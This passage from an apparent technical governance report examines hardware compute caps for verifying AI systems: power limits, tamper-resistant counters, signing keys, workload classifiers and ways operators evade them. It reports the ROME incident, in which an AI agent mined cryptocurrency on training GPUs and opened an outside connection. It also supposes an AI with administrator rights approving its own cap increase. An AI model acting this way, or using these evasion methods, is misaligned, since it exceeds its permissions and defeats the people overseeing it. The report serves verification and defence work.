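For the assistant at a batch of 100, a 440-watt limit would leave a 10 percent margin over the declared load. With 16-bit arithmetic, the two chips could then do at most 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 3.3 times the baseline, compared with 14 times without the limit. 8-bit arithmetic would raise the ceiling because each operation takes less energy. At a batch of 15, the same calculation gives a ceiling above the chips' peak rate, so a power limit is useful only when the declared function leaves much of the chips' power unused.

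The limit would slow the assistant on long prompts. At 440 watts, reading a 4,000-token prompt would take at least 1.2 seconds instead of 0.28. Each chip would be limited to only 220 watts, close to the setting at which the H200 exceeded its cap, so the verifier should test the cap on the real chip before relying on it.

The main advantage of limiting or metering power is that it can be done independently of the operator's software. A GPU's built-in cap is independent only if the operator can't change the setting, which the next section covers. An electronic fuse or a meter on the supply line works without relying on the GPU. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around an H200's supply cables and recorded the GPU's activity without using its own readings. A later section covers how well such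 recordings identify workloads. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection.

A verifier could therefore use a performance counter to enforce the cap of 1.5 times the baseline, and a power limit to detect when the counter fails. If an intruder disabled the counter and ran the assistant's chips at their full 16-bit speed, arithmetic and idle power alone would come to about 1,230 watts, three times the declared load at a batch of 100 and enough for even a crude meter to register. But a hidden 7-billion-parameter model that stayed within the headroom could add as little as 36 watts, and only the counter would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

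## Protecting the limit and its readings from tampering

A counter or power limit can't cap compute if the party it restricts can reset it, raise the permitted total or send the verifier false readings. The protection it needs depends on whether that party can access only its own programs, all the software on the machine, or the machine itself.

### Three adversaries

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant, which rents time on another company's chips, controls its own programs but not the operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. If the verifier trusts the cloud provider, the provider can keep the counter, the cap and the handler in its own software, but it must deny tenants permission to change them.

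An operator who owns the machine controls all of its software and can open the case, so the limit can't depend on the operating system, the hypervisor or the GPU's driver. In *Part II*, the technical part of a study of hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish two kinds of attacker. A covert attacker cheats only if it expects to escape notice, so tampering only has to leave traces that an inspector can find. An overt attacker, such as a state that openly breaks a treaty, doesn't mind being caught, so the chip has to disable itself before anyone can remove the limit.

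An AI system with broad software access has more ability to tamper than a tenant but less than the operator. If the chat assistant gained administrator rights on its server, it could do almost anything the operator can do from a keyboard, such as replacing the driver or trying to install new firmware, but it could not open the case without a person's help. Where people keep the keys that authorise a new cap therefore matters more here than a sealed enclosure. If an engineer stored them on a computer the assistant could log in to, the assistant could approve its own increase.

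| Part of the cap | Against a cloud tenant | Against an AI system with administrator rights | Against an operator who owns the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, cap and stopping mechanism | In the provider's operating system or hypervisor | In signed firmware or on a separate processor | The same, inside a sealed enclosure |
| Keys that authorise a new cap | With the provider | On devices the system can't reach, with a person approving each use | With parties other than the operator |
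| Physical protection | The provider's normal building security | The operator's normal building security | Seals and inspections, or a chip that disables itself |

### From the counter to the verifier

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that the hardware must provide before a verifier can trust readings from an operator's GPU:

1. a path for reading the counters that the operator can't tamper with;
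2. a channel to the verifier in which the hardware signs each reading, with protection against replaying old ones;
3. secure boot of the monitoring software, so that no one can swap it for a more permissive version.

An operation count needs the same protections proposed for a classifier that reads GPU telemetry. A compute cap also needs safe storage for its value and a protected connection to whatever stops the chip.

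Protection starts with secure boot. When the chip powers on, a small program built into it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, so the operator can't reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw. The signature check also has to cover every number the monitoring software uses. If someone changed the assistant's conversion factor from 4,096 FLOP per matrix instruction to 2,048, every reading would be half the true value, even if the instruction count were correct.

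Secure boot is weaker against someone with physical access. Petrie and Aarne warn that interfering with a chip as it checks a signature can make it accept an invalid one. Chip designers can reduce the risk by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results.

The path that readings take from the counter is a weak point on current chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. One remedy is to read the counters from inside the GPU. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which can reach everything on the chip. New firmware for one of those processors could read the count without sending it through the operator's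 driver. NVIDIA would have to sign that firmware, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm what it does on a proprietary chip.

The verifier should request each signed reading with a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip replies with the nonce, its identity, its firmware version, the current cap and the running total of operations, and signs the whole message with a key that never leaves the hardware. Without the nonce, an operator could record a reading when the chip is lightly used and send it again when the chip is busy.

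The running total of FLOP should never decrease. It grows by 8.4 × 10¹⁶ every ten minutes when the assistant runs at its declared load, and by 1.26 × 10¹⁷ when it runs at its cap. If two readings go missing, the third still shows how much computation the chips did in the meantime.

The hardware also needs a trustworthy clock. If the clock that times the refills ran at twice the correct speed, the chips would get two budgets in each real period, doubling the effective cap. Restarting a chip would also get around the cap if the chip began each session with a full budget. The chip should either save its remaining budget in protected memory or start with none.

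### Authorised changes to the cap

The verifier has to change the cap whenever it re-measures the baseline, so the hardware must accept new values, but only from authorized parties. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor, their name for the secure processor beside the accelerator, should require signatures from several named parties. It checks each signature against a stored list, ignores duplicates and signatures from parties not on the list, and accepts the update once enough different parties have signed. Changing the whole firmware might require four signatures out of five, while setting a new cap within an agreed range might require only three.

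Signatures alone don't stop an operator from reinstalling an older cap, because the old cap's signatures remain valid. Suppose the assistant becomes three times as efficient and the verifier lowers its cap from 2.1 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Reinstalling the old cap would triple the permitted rate. Each cap therefore needs a version number, and the chip must reject any cap with a lower version number than the latest it has accepted.

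The operator could also decline to install the new cap. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire and state the oldest version the chip may still run. With a three-month licence, an operator could ignore a lower cap for up to three months. A shorter licence reduces this delay but makes more work for the operator, especially at a site with no internet connection, where a one-way data link could bring licences in without letting anything out.

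### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a design for protecting all these parts from an operator with physical access. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure surrounds both.

For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne put a component they call an interlock on the only path by which instructions and data enter the accelerator. The guarantee processor can use the interlock to monitor or block everything that passes through it, and to encrypt data leaving the enclosure. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's NVLink connections would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's own.

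The interlock doesn't directly measure the arithmetic inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume it can count FLOP using performance counters, the kernels sent to the chip, or estimates based on power. The enclosure protects those readings from tampering, but it can't correct a counter that misses 8-bit operations.

They also explain how to count work that passes between chips. Suppose one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried only a single total, the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. To avoid this, each interlock keeps a separate figure for every chip that contributed and replaces it only when a higher one arrives, so the total is 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

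They prefer to put an interlock built by an outside firm in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because owners can replace the card without redesigning the GPU. This placement suits large training runs spread over many servers. But the assistant's two GPUs could sit in one server and exchange data over NVLink, so requests and answers would pass through the network card but the traffic between the chips would not. To get more information, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory directly, and a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify what it read.

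The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, for example through seals and cameras like those used for nuclear materials. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and erases its keys or disables the accelerator when the sensors detect a breach. It usually needs a battery to keep working when the power is off.

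Secure enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices on sale with the highest rating under a US government standard, and no one had publicly broken any of them. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and an attacker could get in through any opening for air or coolant.

Repairs are another problem, because an enclosure is safest if no one opens it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. That is about one stop per GPU every five years, so a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would average one stop roughly every 26 days. Many stops would not require opening the rack, and spare chips inside could replace failed ones, but a rack-sized enclosure would still be hard to keep shut. Sealing each chip separately avoids this but requires a new design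 for every type of chip.

Petrie and Aarne have no price for a finished device. Their rough guess is that data centres would tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in total cost in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong high-level support. They estimate that development would cost $10 million to $100 million, including 2 to 10 person-years of work on a tamper-evident enclosure and 12 to 44 on the guarantee processor. Most of the remaining work is on describing and checking whole workloads, which a simple cap on operations might not need.

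Ansari also notes that no one has yet published how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor, and that a design with only one such processor has a single point of failure.

### Tests that don't rely on the firmware

Monfared and colleagues consider what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU's firmware. In their approach, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long the GPU took. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer arrives later.

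They tested four kinds of puzzle on real NVIDIA T4 and H100 GPUs:

| Puzzle | What slows the answer |
|---|---|
| Searching for an input whose hash (a scrambled fixed-length code) falls below a target | Competition for general-purpose cores and memory |
| A long chain of squarings, each needing the previous result | Competition for general-purpose cores |
| Multiplying large matrices | Competition for the matrix units |
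| Hashing a large block of random data stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the data out of that memory |

The matrix puzzle comes closest to measuring what a compute cap limits. On an H100, the puzzle took longer when a language model was running, and larger models delayed it more. But a verifier can't tell from the delay alone whether the declared model or a hidden one caused it. The verifier would also need to know how busy the declared function was at that moment.

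The memory test is more direct. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator can't compress, then asks questions about it at random times. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the answers arrive late. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, they took over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion parameters left too little room for the data, and the test detected the resulting delay.

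For the chat assistant, this test could take up memory that a hidden model would need. Its two H200s have 282 gigabytes of memory. If the weights take 140 and the key-value cache takes 60, the verifier could fill the other 82 with random data. A hidden model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights, so the operator would have to move some of the random data or shrink the cache. Shrinking the cache would be easy at night, when few people use the service. A hidden job could also avoid needing a second set of weights by using the assistant's own model.

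The first three puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows the declared work. The memory test hardly slows that work but occupies a lot of memory. Monfared and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed detections, and say their measurements do not prove that a GPU ran a program correctly. They also accept that another GPU of the same model could answer the puzzles, so an operator might use a spare chip to pass the tests for the capped one. These tests can supplement a protected counter but can't replace it.

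### Readiness

In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. The rating "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation that builds on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can withstand determined attackers | Requires R&D |
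| On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Control of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

Ansari relays development and deployment times for on-chip metering that total 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for new chips with built-in flexHEG to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They expect deployment within 2 to 4 years if outside firms could add flexHEG to existing chips without much difficulty. They also mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power rather than counting operations.

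Wide deployment matters most for a treaty, which has to cover most of the world's advanced chips. A verifier capping only the assistant would need two suitable GPUs, so it could start as soon as the first ones were available. To check a cloud tenant, it could start even sooner by using counters that the provider controls.

Ansari also argues that hardware doesn't have to withstand every attack. Defeating it should cost commercial actors and well-resourced groups more than complying, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw planted during design or manufacture is more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

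### Secrecy, keys and misuse of the limit

Even a simple operation count reveals business information, since readings every ten minutes would show when the assistant is busy and how fast its use is growing. The guarantee processor could instead sign a statement that the count had stayed below the cap. This would keep the traffic figures private, but the verifier would no longer see the count approaching the cap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that careless designs could also give governments a new means of surveillance.

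Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public, although makers of secure hardware often keep their designs secret to make attacks harder. Publishing it would let parties who distrust the maker look for backdoors and compare randomly chosen chips with the published design. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. That would protect against one faulty or compromised processor, but it would also add suppliers who might try to sabotage the chip.

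Whoever controls the signing keys controls the cap. If a new cap needs *m* signatures out of *n*, a thief has to steal *m* keys to forge approval, and *n* − *m* + 1 parties can block a change by refusing to sign. With three out of five, it takes three parties to approve a change or to block one. Requiring all five makes forgery harder but lets a single party block an urgent security fix. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of shared control.

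Anyone who can lower the cap can also slow or stop the service. A government could use that power against a rival country's companies, and an established AI firm might press a regulator to use it against competitors. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist remote controls that leave this power with a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States. Petrie and Aarne add that a state could plant hidden flaws in flexHEG to sabotage other countries' accelerators.

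Petrie and Aarne discuss one safeguard, a minimum level of service that no later update can take away. For the assistant, the firmware could reject any cap below the baseline of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s unless the operator also signed it. Hostile signatories could then remove the headroom but not shut the service down. However, the operator could abuse this rule after a threefold gain in efficiency by refusing to sign a lower cap, which would keep the cap at no less than three times what the declared function needs. Petrie and Aarne also note that if the protected minimum contains a security flaw, no one can repair it without the operator's cooperation.

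## How well resource readings have revealed undeclared work

No one has built the compute cap described here, so we don't know how often it would be right. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tried to identify what a machine was running from its resource readings. Most use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into groups. It uses patterns across many readings, such as power that rises and falls at regular intervals. A cap only compares one number, the operation count, with a limit, so we can't infer its accuracy from a classifier's.

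A compute cap and a workload classifier can give conflicting results for the same workload. Suppose a chat assistant's operator trains a small model at night, when few people use the service. The compute count stays under the cap, but the classifier may detect the training. If a news event then doubles the assistant's daytime traffic, the count exceeds the cap while the classifier detects only ordinary inference.

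A single measure is also a poor guide to the type of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP per byte of memory traffic, for 286 non-training configurations on an H100. They picked borderline cases, and 101 of them (35 percent) fell within the range typical of training. Reading a prompt in 32-bit numbers had almost exactly the same intensity as training. A cap can show that a chip did more work than declared, but a verifier needs other readings to identify that work.

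### Recognising training from GPU telemetry

In their main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari used the nine once-a-second telemetry readings described earlier. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to make the training look like something else.

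They cut the recordings into overlapping windows and calculated 166 features for each, including the average power, how much it varied and whether it repeated. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified whether the GPU was training. With 30-second windows and data from all nine models, it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training (its false positive rate). Five-second windows were almost as accurate.

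The classifier's training data could have included other runs of the same workloads, which makes a test easier. In a stricter test on undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari held back every run of one workload at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. When trained on eight GPU models, the classifier was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the ninth. When trained on a single consumer GPU, however, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50 percent.

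Disguised training was harder to recognise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier. A classifier that had learned only from ordinary work caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. Once it had seen examples of a particular disguise, it caught that disguise every time. An operator could still invent a new one, so they also tested each of the 20 families of disguise on a classifier that had learned from the others:

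| Disguises new to the classifier | Average detection | Lowest for any family |
|---|---|---|
| 14 families on one GPU | 93.8 percent | 59 percent |
| 4 families on several GPUs | 99.9 percent | 99.6 percent |
| These 18 families together | 95.2 percent | 59 percent |
| 2 families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 65 percent | 43 percent |
| All 20 families | 92.2 percent | 43 percent |

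The averages weight every disguise equally, but an operator would choose whichever worked best. For an operator who knows how the classifier works, the relevant result is the 43 to 87 percent detection rate for the two families designed with that knowledge. Detection was nearly perfect for jobs that use many GPUs, as large training runs do, so the weakness mainly concerns small jobs, which are also the most likely to fit into a capped chip's headroom.

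Rahman and Tajdari argue that the detector has a physical advantage, because an evader can spread the extra energy that training needs over a longer time or train less, but cannot avoid using it. For the same reason, a compute cap limits hidden training however well the operator disguises it. If the operation count is accurate, changing the pattern of the work does not make room for more operations under the cap.

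The classifier proposed for real use would not enforce such a limit. It first checks whether the workload is AI and then whether it is training. The second check leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so that an operator can't fool it by imitating the levels of a chip built for inference. If the chat assistant ran at twice its declared load, the classifier could correctly report inference and miss the increase.

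A power meter revealed work that the GPU readings missed. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with the power drawn at the wall socket. The difference, which is the power used by the rest of the computer, was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads. Some disguises kept the CPU so busy that the difference rose to between 180 and 230 watts. An undeclared program on the assistant's CPU might show up the same way, even if no GPU counter recorded it.

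The tests covered only NVIDIA chips on machines with up to eight GPUs, and did not include an inference service with many simultaneous users. The 3.06 percent false positive rate may therefore not hold for a service like the assistant, whose load changes from minute to minute.

### Recognising training from supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around an H200's supply cables, so their readings didn't depend on the GPU's own telemetry. They sampled the current 10 million times per second and recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. These covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

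The classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Guessing "training" every time would have scored 55 percent. Accuracy was still 94.6 percent at 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

They then recorded another 680 traces of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise. After learning from the other three kinds, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training in three cases. In the fourth it caught 48 to 88 percent. They raised this to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that looks for a brief drop in current when the model updates its weights. They wrote the rule to catch this particular disguise, so the improved figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle the next one. (Gargiulo and Kulp give Rahman and Tajdari's average for unseen disguises as 98.2 percent, but that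 is the accuracy on the pooled data. The average over all 20 families was 92.2 percent.)

The disguises also slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. A cap would slow it further because the hidden job would also have to stay within the headroom.

This method measures the amount of work even less directly than telemetry does. The probe registers only changes in current faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it misses steady current, and the classifier ignores the size of the signal. A verifier would need a different meter to enforce a power limit.

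The experiment was simpler than live use in two ways. Each workload ran alone in a continuous loop, so no trace contained a declared service with a small undeclared job running beside it. The inference traces covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a chat assistant's time. All the traces came from one H200, so the results may not carry over to other chips.

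### Execution time in embedded controllers

Older work on embedded controllers, the small computers that run machines such as pumps and motors, is more like a compute cap because it compares a measurement with an expected range. A controller repeats the same short program many times per second, and each pass takes almost the same time. If an intruder adds instructions, each pass takes longer.

Two research designs, S3A and SecureCore, detect intruders by checking how long code takes to run. In S3A, trusted hardware beside a machine's controller times the control program. If the time falls outside the expected range, a simpler backup controller takes over the machine. SecureCore uses one core of a processor to monitor another, comparing the duration of each block of code with a statistical profile recorded beforehand.

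Both designs can use a narrow range because the controller's normal work hardly varies. A chat assistant's work varies far more. In the idealised traffic used earlier, the total over one minute has a standard deviation of 18 percent, so the verifier has to leave a wide margin that undeclared work can use. A compute cap would be most sensitive for an AI system with a similarly regular task, such as checking an image of every item on a production line.

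### Covert cryptocurrency mining

Mining is the repeated calculation that keeps many cryptocurrencies running and earns new coins for whoever does it. Criminals often run it on other people's computers, which makes it a common form of undeclared work. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise it with performance counters and similar counts kept by the operating system. They recorded 28 kinds of event ten times per second on two laptops, collecting 1,100 samples on each. Half the samples came from mining 11 currencies and half from 11 other tasks, including video calls, games and 3D rendering.

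The best classifier was 100 percent accurate on one laptop and 99.9 percent on the other. Five-second samples were long enough. It also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs it had not seen before, because every mining program has to run the same core calculation. But a classifier trained on one type of processor did not work on another.

These near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Gangwal and colleagues recorded each program separately and restarted the computer between samples. They also assumed that the miner wants as much profit as possible and so won't slow down to avoid detection. An intruder on a capped chip has a reason to slow down, because a job that stays within the headroom never triggers the cap.

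Gangwal and colleagues consider monitoring processor load alone ineffective because it raises false alarms and misses miners. This objection partly applies to a compute cap, which is also a kind of load monitoring. On a personal computer, high load is weak evidence of mining because the owner may be playing a game. With a declared service, the verifier has a baseline for comparison, which should reduce false alarms. The baseline helps less with missed miners because some pause while the owner is using the computer, and a hidden job on the assistant's chips could likewise run only when the service was quiet.

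### The dispute over malware

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether performance counters can detect malware. In 2013, Demme, Maycock and colleagues tested the idea on 503 malicious programs and 210 others in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters*. They reasoned that criminals can easily rewrite a program's code but can't change what it has to do. A program that tracks someone's location, for example, still has to start the GPS receiver, wait for a signal and send the data. They trained classifiers on a few variants of each malware family, then tested whether the classifiers could detect other variants.

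Demme and colleagues detected some mobile malware with nearly 90 percent accuracy and 3 percent false positives. They were identifying whole programs, which they expected to be easier than detecting small deviations in a program that otherwise behaves normally. Finding a modest addition to a declared AI service is more like the harder problem.

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) challenged this approach in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* They argued that counters record what a processor does, while what makes software malicious is often its purpose. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and a careful user may encrypt the same files for privacy. The processor does the same kind of work in both cases, and the counters don't record whether the attacker or the user holds the key.

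Zhou and colleagues also objected that several earlier studies had trained and tested their classifiers on measurements of the same programs. Antivirus companies receive thousands of new malware samples every day, so a useful detector has to work on programs that were not in its training data. They therefore kept the training and test programs separate. They used 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs, and repeated their tests 1,000 times with different divisions of the data.

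In one study of malware detection from resource readings, the best classifier had an F1 score of 81 percent (a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct). More than 20 percent of its alarms were false, even though half of the programs tested were malicious. The researchers estimated that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a standard installation of Windows 7. Single tests could also be misleading, as one neural network scored 79 percent in one test but only 36 percent over repeated tests.

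In a final test, the researchers hid ransomware inside Notepad++, a harmless text editor. None of the classifiers detected the combination, even after training on the editor and the ransomware separately. Of the malware tests, this one is closest to functional expansion, because the program kept its declared function and gained another. A compute cap would have caught the addition only if the encryption needed more computation than the headroom allowed.

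Later studies have not settled the dispute. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) wrote in a follow-up article, *A Cautionary Tale*, that many researchers had since avoided the flaws they had pointed out. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy depends on the number of events counted, using 3,700 malicious and 3,700 harmless samples. A small neural network was 82 percent accurate with sixteen events, 79 percent with four and 77 percent with two. The small loss matters because processors can count only a few events at once, but the network still misclassified almost one sample in five with all sixteen.

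The objection about purpose affects a compute cap less than a malware detector, because a verifier can tell from a count that a chip did too much work without knowing what the work was for. The objection applies again once the chip reaches the cap and the verifier wants to know why.

### The ROME incident

In one documented case, an AI system itself added undeclared work. *Let It Flow*, a technical report from late 2025, describes ROME, an AI agent from Alibaba that writes and runs code. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and learns from the ones that succeed. According to the report, the agent used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which no one had asked it to do and its tasks didn't require.

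The activity was discovered early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times and in different training runs.

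The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself. In one episode it had also opened a connection from the cloud to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic.

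*Let It Flow* doesn't report how much computation the mining used, so readers can't tell whether a compute cap would have caught it. The mining took capacity away from training, and if it only replaced declared work, total compute may not have risen. A counter limited to floating-point operations could also have missed it, because many mining algorithms use mainly integer operations. A classifier might have done better, since Rahman and Tajdari could distinguish mining from other work, as could Gangwal and colleagues, but neither group tested an agent that mined in short episodes during training.

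Network traffic also exposed covert mining at a university in early 2018. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) reports that security staff received an alert because computers in one department kept contacting mining pools, groups of miners who share their work and earnings. The investigators thought the mining would have been much harder to detect if the computers had contacted the pools less. Both cases suggest that a verifier should watch the assistant's connections as well as its operation count. But hidden work that needs little communication, such as training on data already stored on the machine, would leave fewer traces in network traffic.

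### How many alarms would be true

An alarm's reliability depends on how common undeclared work is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. If a fraction *p* of all windows contain undeclared work, the detector catches a fraction *r* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, then the share of alarms that are true is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 98.9 percent of windows that contain hidden training (*r*) and 3.06 percent of windows that don't (*f*). If one window in 1,000 contains hidden training, 100 out of 100,000 windows do, and the classifier flags about 99 of them. It also flags about 3,060 of the other 99,900, so only about 3 percent of its alarms are correct.

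In their test, 97.4 percent of the positive results were correct. The difference arises because most of their runs were training, while a verifier would expect most windows from an honest operator to contain no training. The table shows how the share of positive results that are correct changes with the base rate (how often hidden training occurs). The last column assumes a detector with the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

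| Windows with hidden training | True alarms, 3.06 percent false positives | True alarms, 0.1 percent false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 25 percent | 91 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 percent | 9 percent |

With 30-second windows and one window in 1,000 containing hidden training, a single GPU would produce about 88 false alarms and 3 true ones per day. No one could investigate that many alarms across a large data centre. The classifier outputs a probability of training, so the verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more hidden training.

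Another option is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious windows in a row. If errors in different windows were independent, requiring three would reduce false alarms to about one every twelve days. But errors often come in runs. If part of the declared work looks like training, the classifier may flag every window until that part ends.

The same calculation applies to a compute cap. With k at 1.5 and one-minute windows, the chat assistant's idealised traffic causes nine false alarms a day. If a hidden job pushes the count over the cap in one window in 1,000, it adds about 1.4 true alarms a day, so about 14 percent of all alarms are true. With ten-minute windows, false alarms almost disappear, so nearly every alarm is true, but the hidden job has to push the ten-minute total over the cap to cause one. A job that stays within the headroom causes no alarm with either window.

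A verifier could combine the two methods by running the classifier only on windows in which the count had reached the cap. With one-minute windows, 14 percent of these would contain undeclared work, compared with 0.1 percent of all windows. If the hidden job was training and the classifier kept its usual accuracy, about 84 percent of its alarms would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because a rush of long prompts can push the assistant over its cap and also look like training to the classifier.

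## Functions that can be added without extra compute

Suppose the chat assistant has stayed under its cap for a year. A verifier might conclude that it gained no new function in that time, but this conclusion needs three premises:

1. The counters recorded all the computation the system did.
2. Any new function adds to that computation.
3. The added computation is larger than the headroom.

All three premises can be false. Counters can miss some units and number formats, and the headroom is large enough to run a second, smaller model. Better counters and a lower k would reduce both problems. But the premise that a new function adds computation would be false even with a perfect counter and no headroom, because a language model can often do something new with exactly the same amount of computation.

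### Why the cost doesn't depend on the subject

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The compute per token in a dense transformer, 2*N* + 4*TLnd*, depends on the size of the model and the length of the context, but not on the text's content.

In each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers and multiplies it by matrices of weights. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, whatever its value, so the number of operations stays the same when retraining changes the weights or a different text changes the list. With contexts of equal length, the assistant uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce 500 tokens of either cookery advice or instructions for making a poison.

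Some designs let tokens skip part of the model. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), each layer processes only a set number of tokens, such as half of them. The text affects which tokens are chosen, but the total compute stays fixed because the number of tokens is set in advance.

Mixture-of-experts models usually send each token through a fixed number of experts, which also keeps the compute per token constant. An operator can even add experts without raising it. *DynaMoE* (2026) explains that the total number of parameters affects storage but not the FLOP per token, since only the selected experts run. Giving Mixtral 8×7B another eight experts would raise its total from 46.7 billion parameters to about 92 billion. Each token would still use two experts and about 12.9 billion parameters, though choosing between more experts would take a little extra compute. The new experts would take up about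 90 gigabytes of memory in a 16-bit format, so a memory test would be more likely to reveal them than an operation count.

A few models vary the amount of compute they use per token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash, in which some experts pass a token on unchanged and do no computation. The compute used for a token therefore depends on which experts the model routes it to.

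### Additions with the same operation count

The simplest way to add a function is to retrain the model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, but it doesn't change the number of parameters or the shapes of the matrices. Training takes compute, but the operator can do it on other chips and copy the new weights to the capped ones.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weights alone and trained two small matrices for each large one they wanted to change. If *W*₀ is an original matrix, the adapted one is

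*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*,

where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows. The number *r*, called the rank, can be as low as 1 or 2. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀, so the operator can add the two together before running the model. After this merge, the model does exactly as many operations per token as before.

Merging also takes very little computation. Calculating *BA* takes about 2*r* FLOP per weight, and processing a token takes about 2, so merging takes about as much computation as processing *r* tokens. If the operator adapted every matrix in the chat assistant with a rank of 16, the merge would take as much computation as the assistant uses in 16 milliseconds at its declared load.

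Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better on four families of model, with tasks that included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, an adapter of rank 4 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. An intruder could send the adapter over an ordinary internet connection in seconds. Ready-made adapters are also easy to find, since people had created hundreds of thousands of them by 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023).

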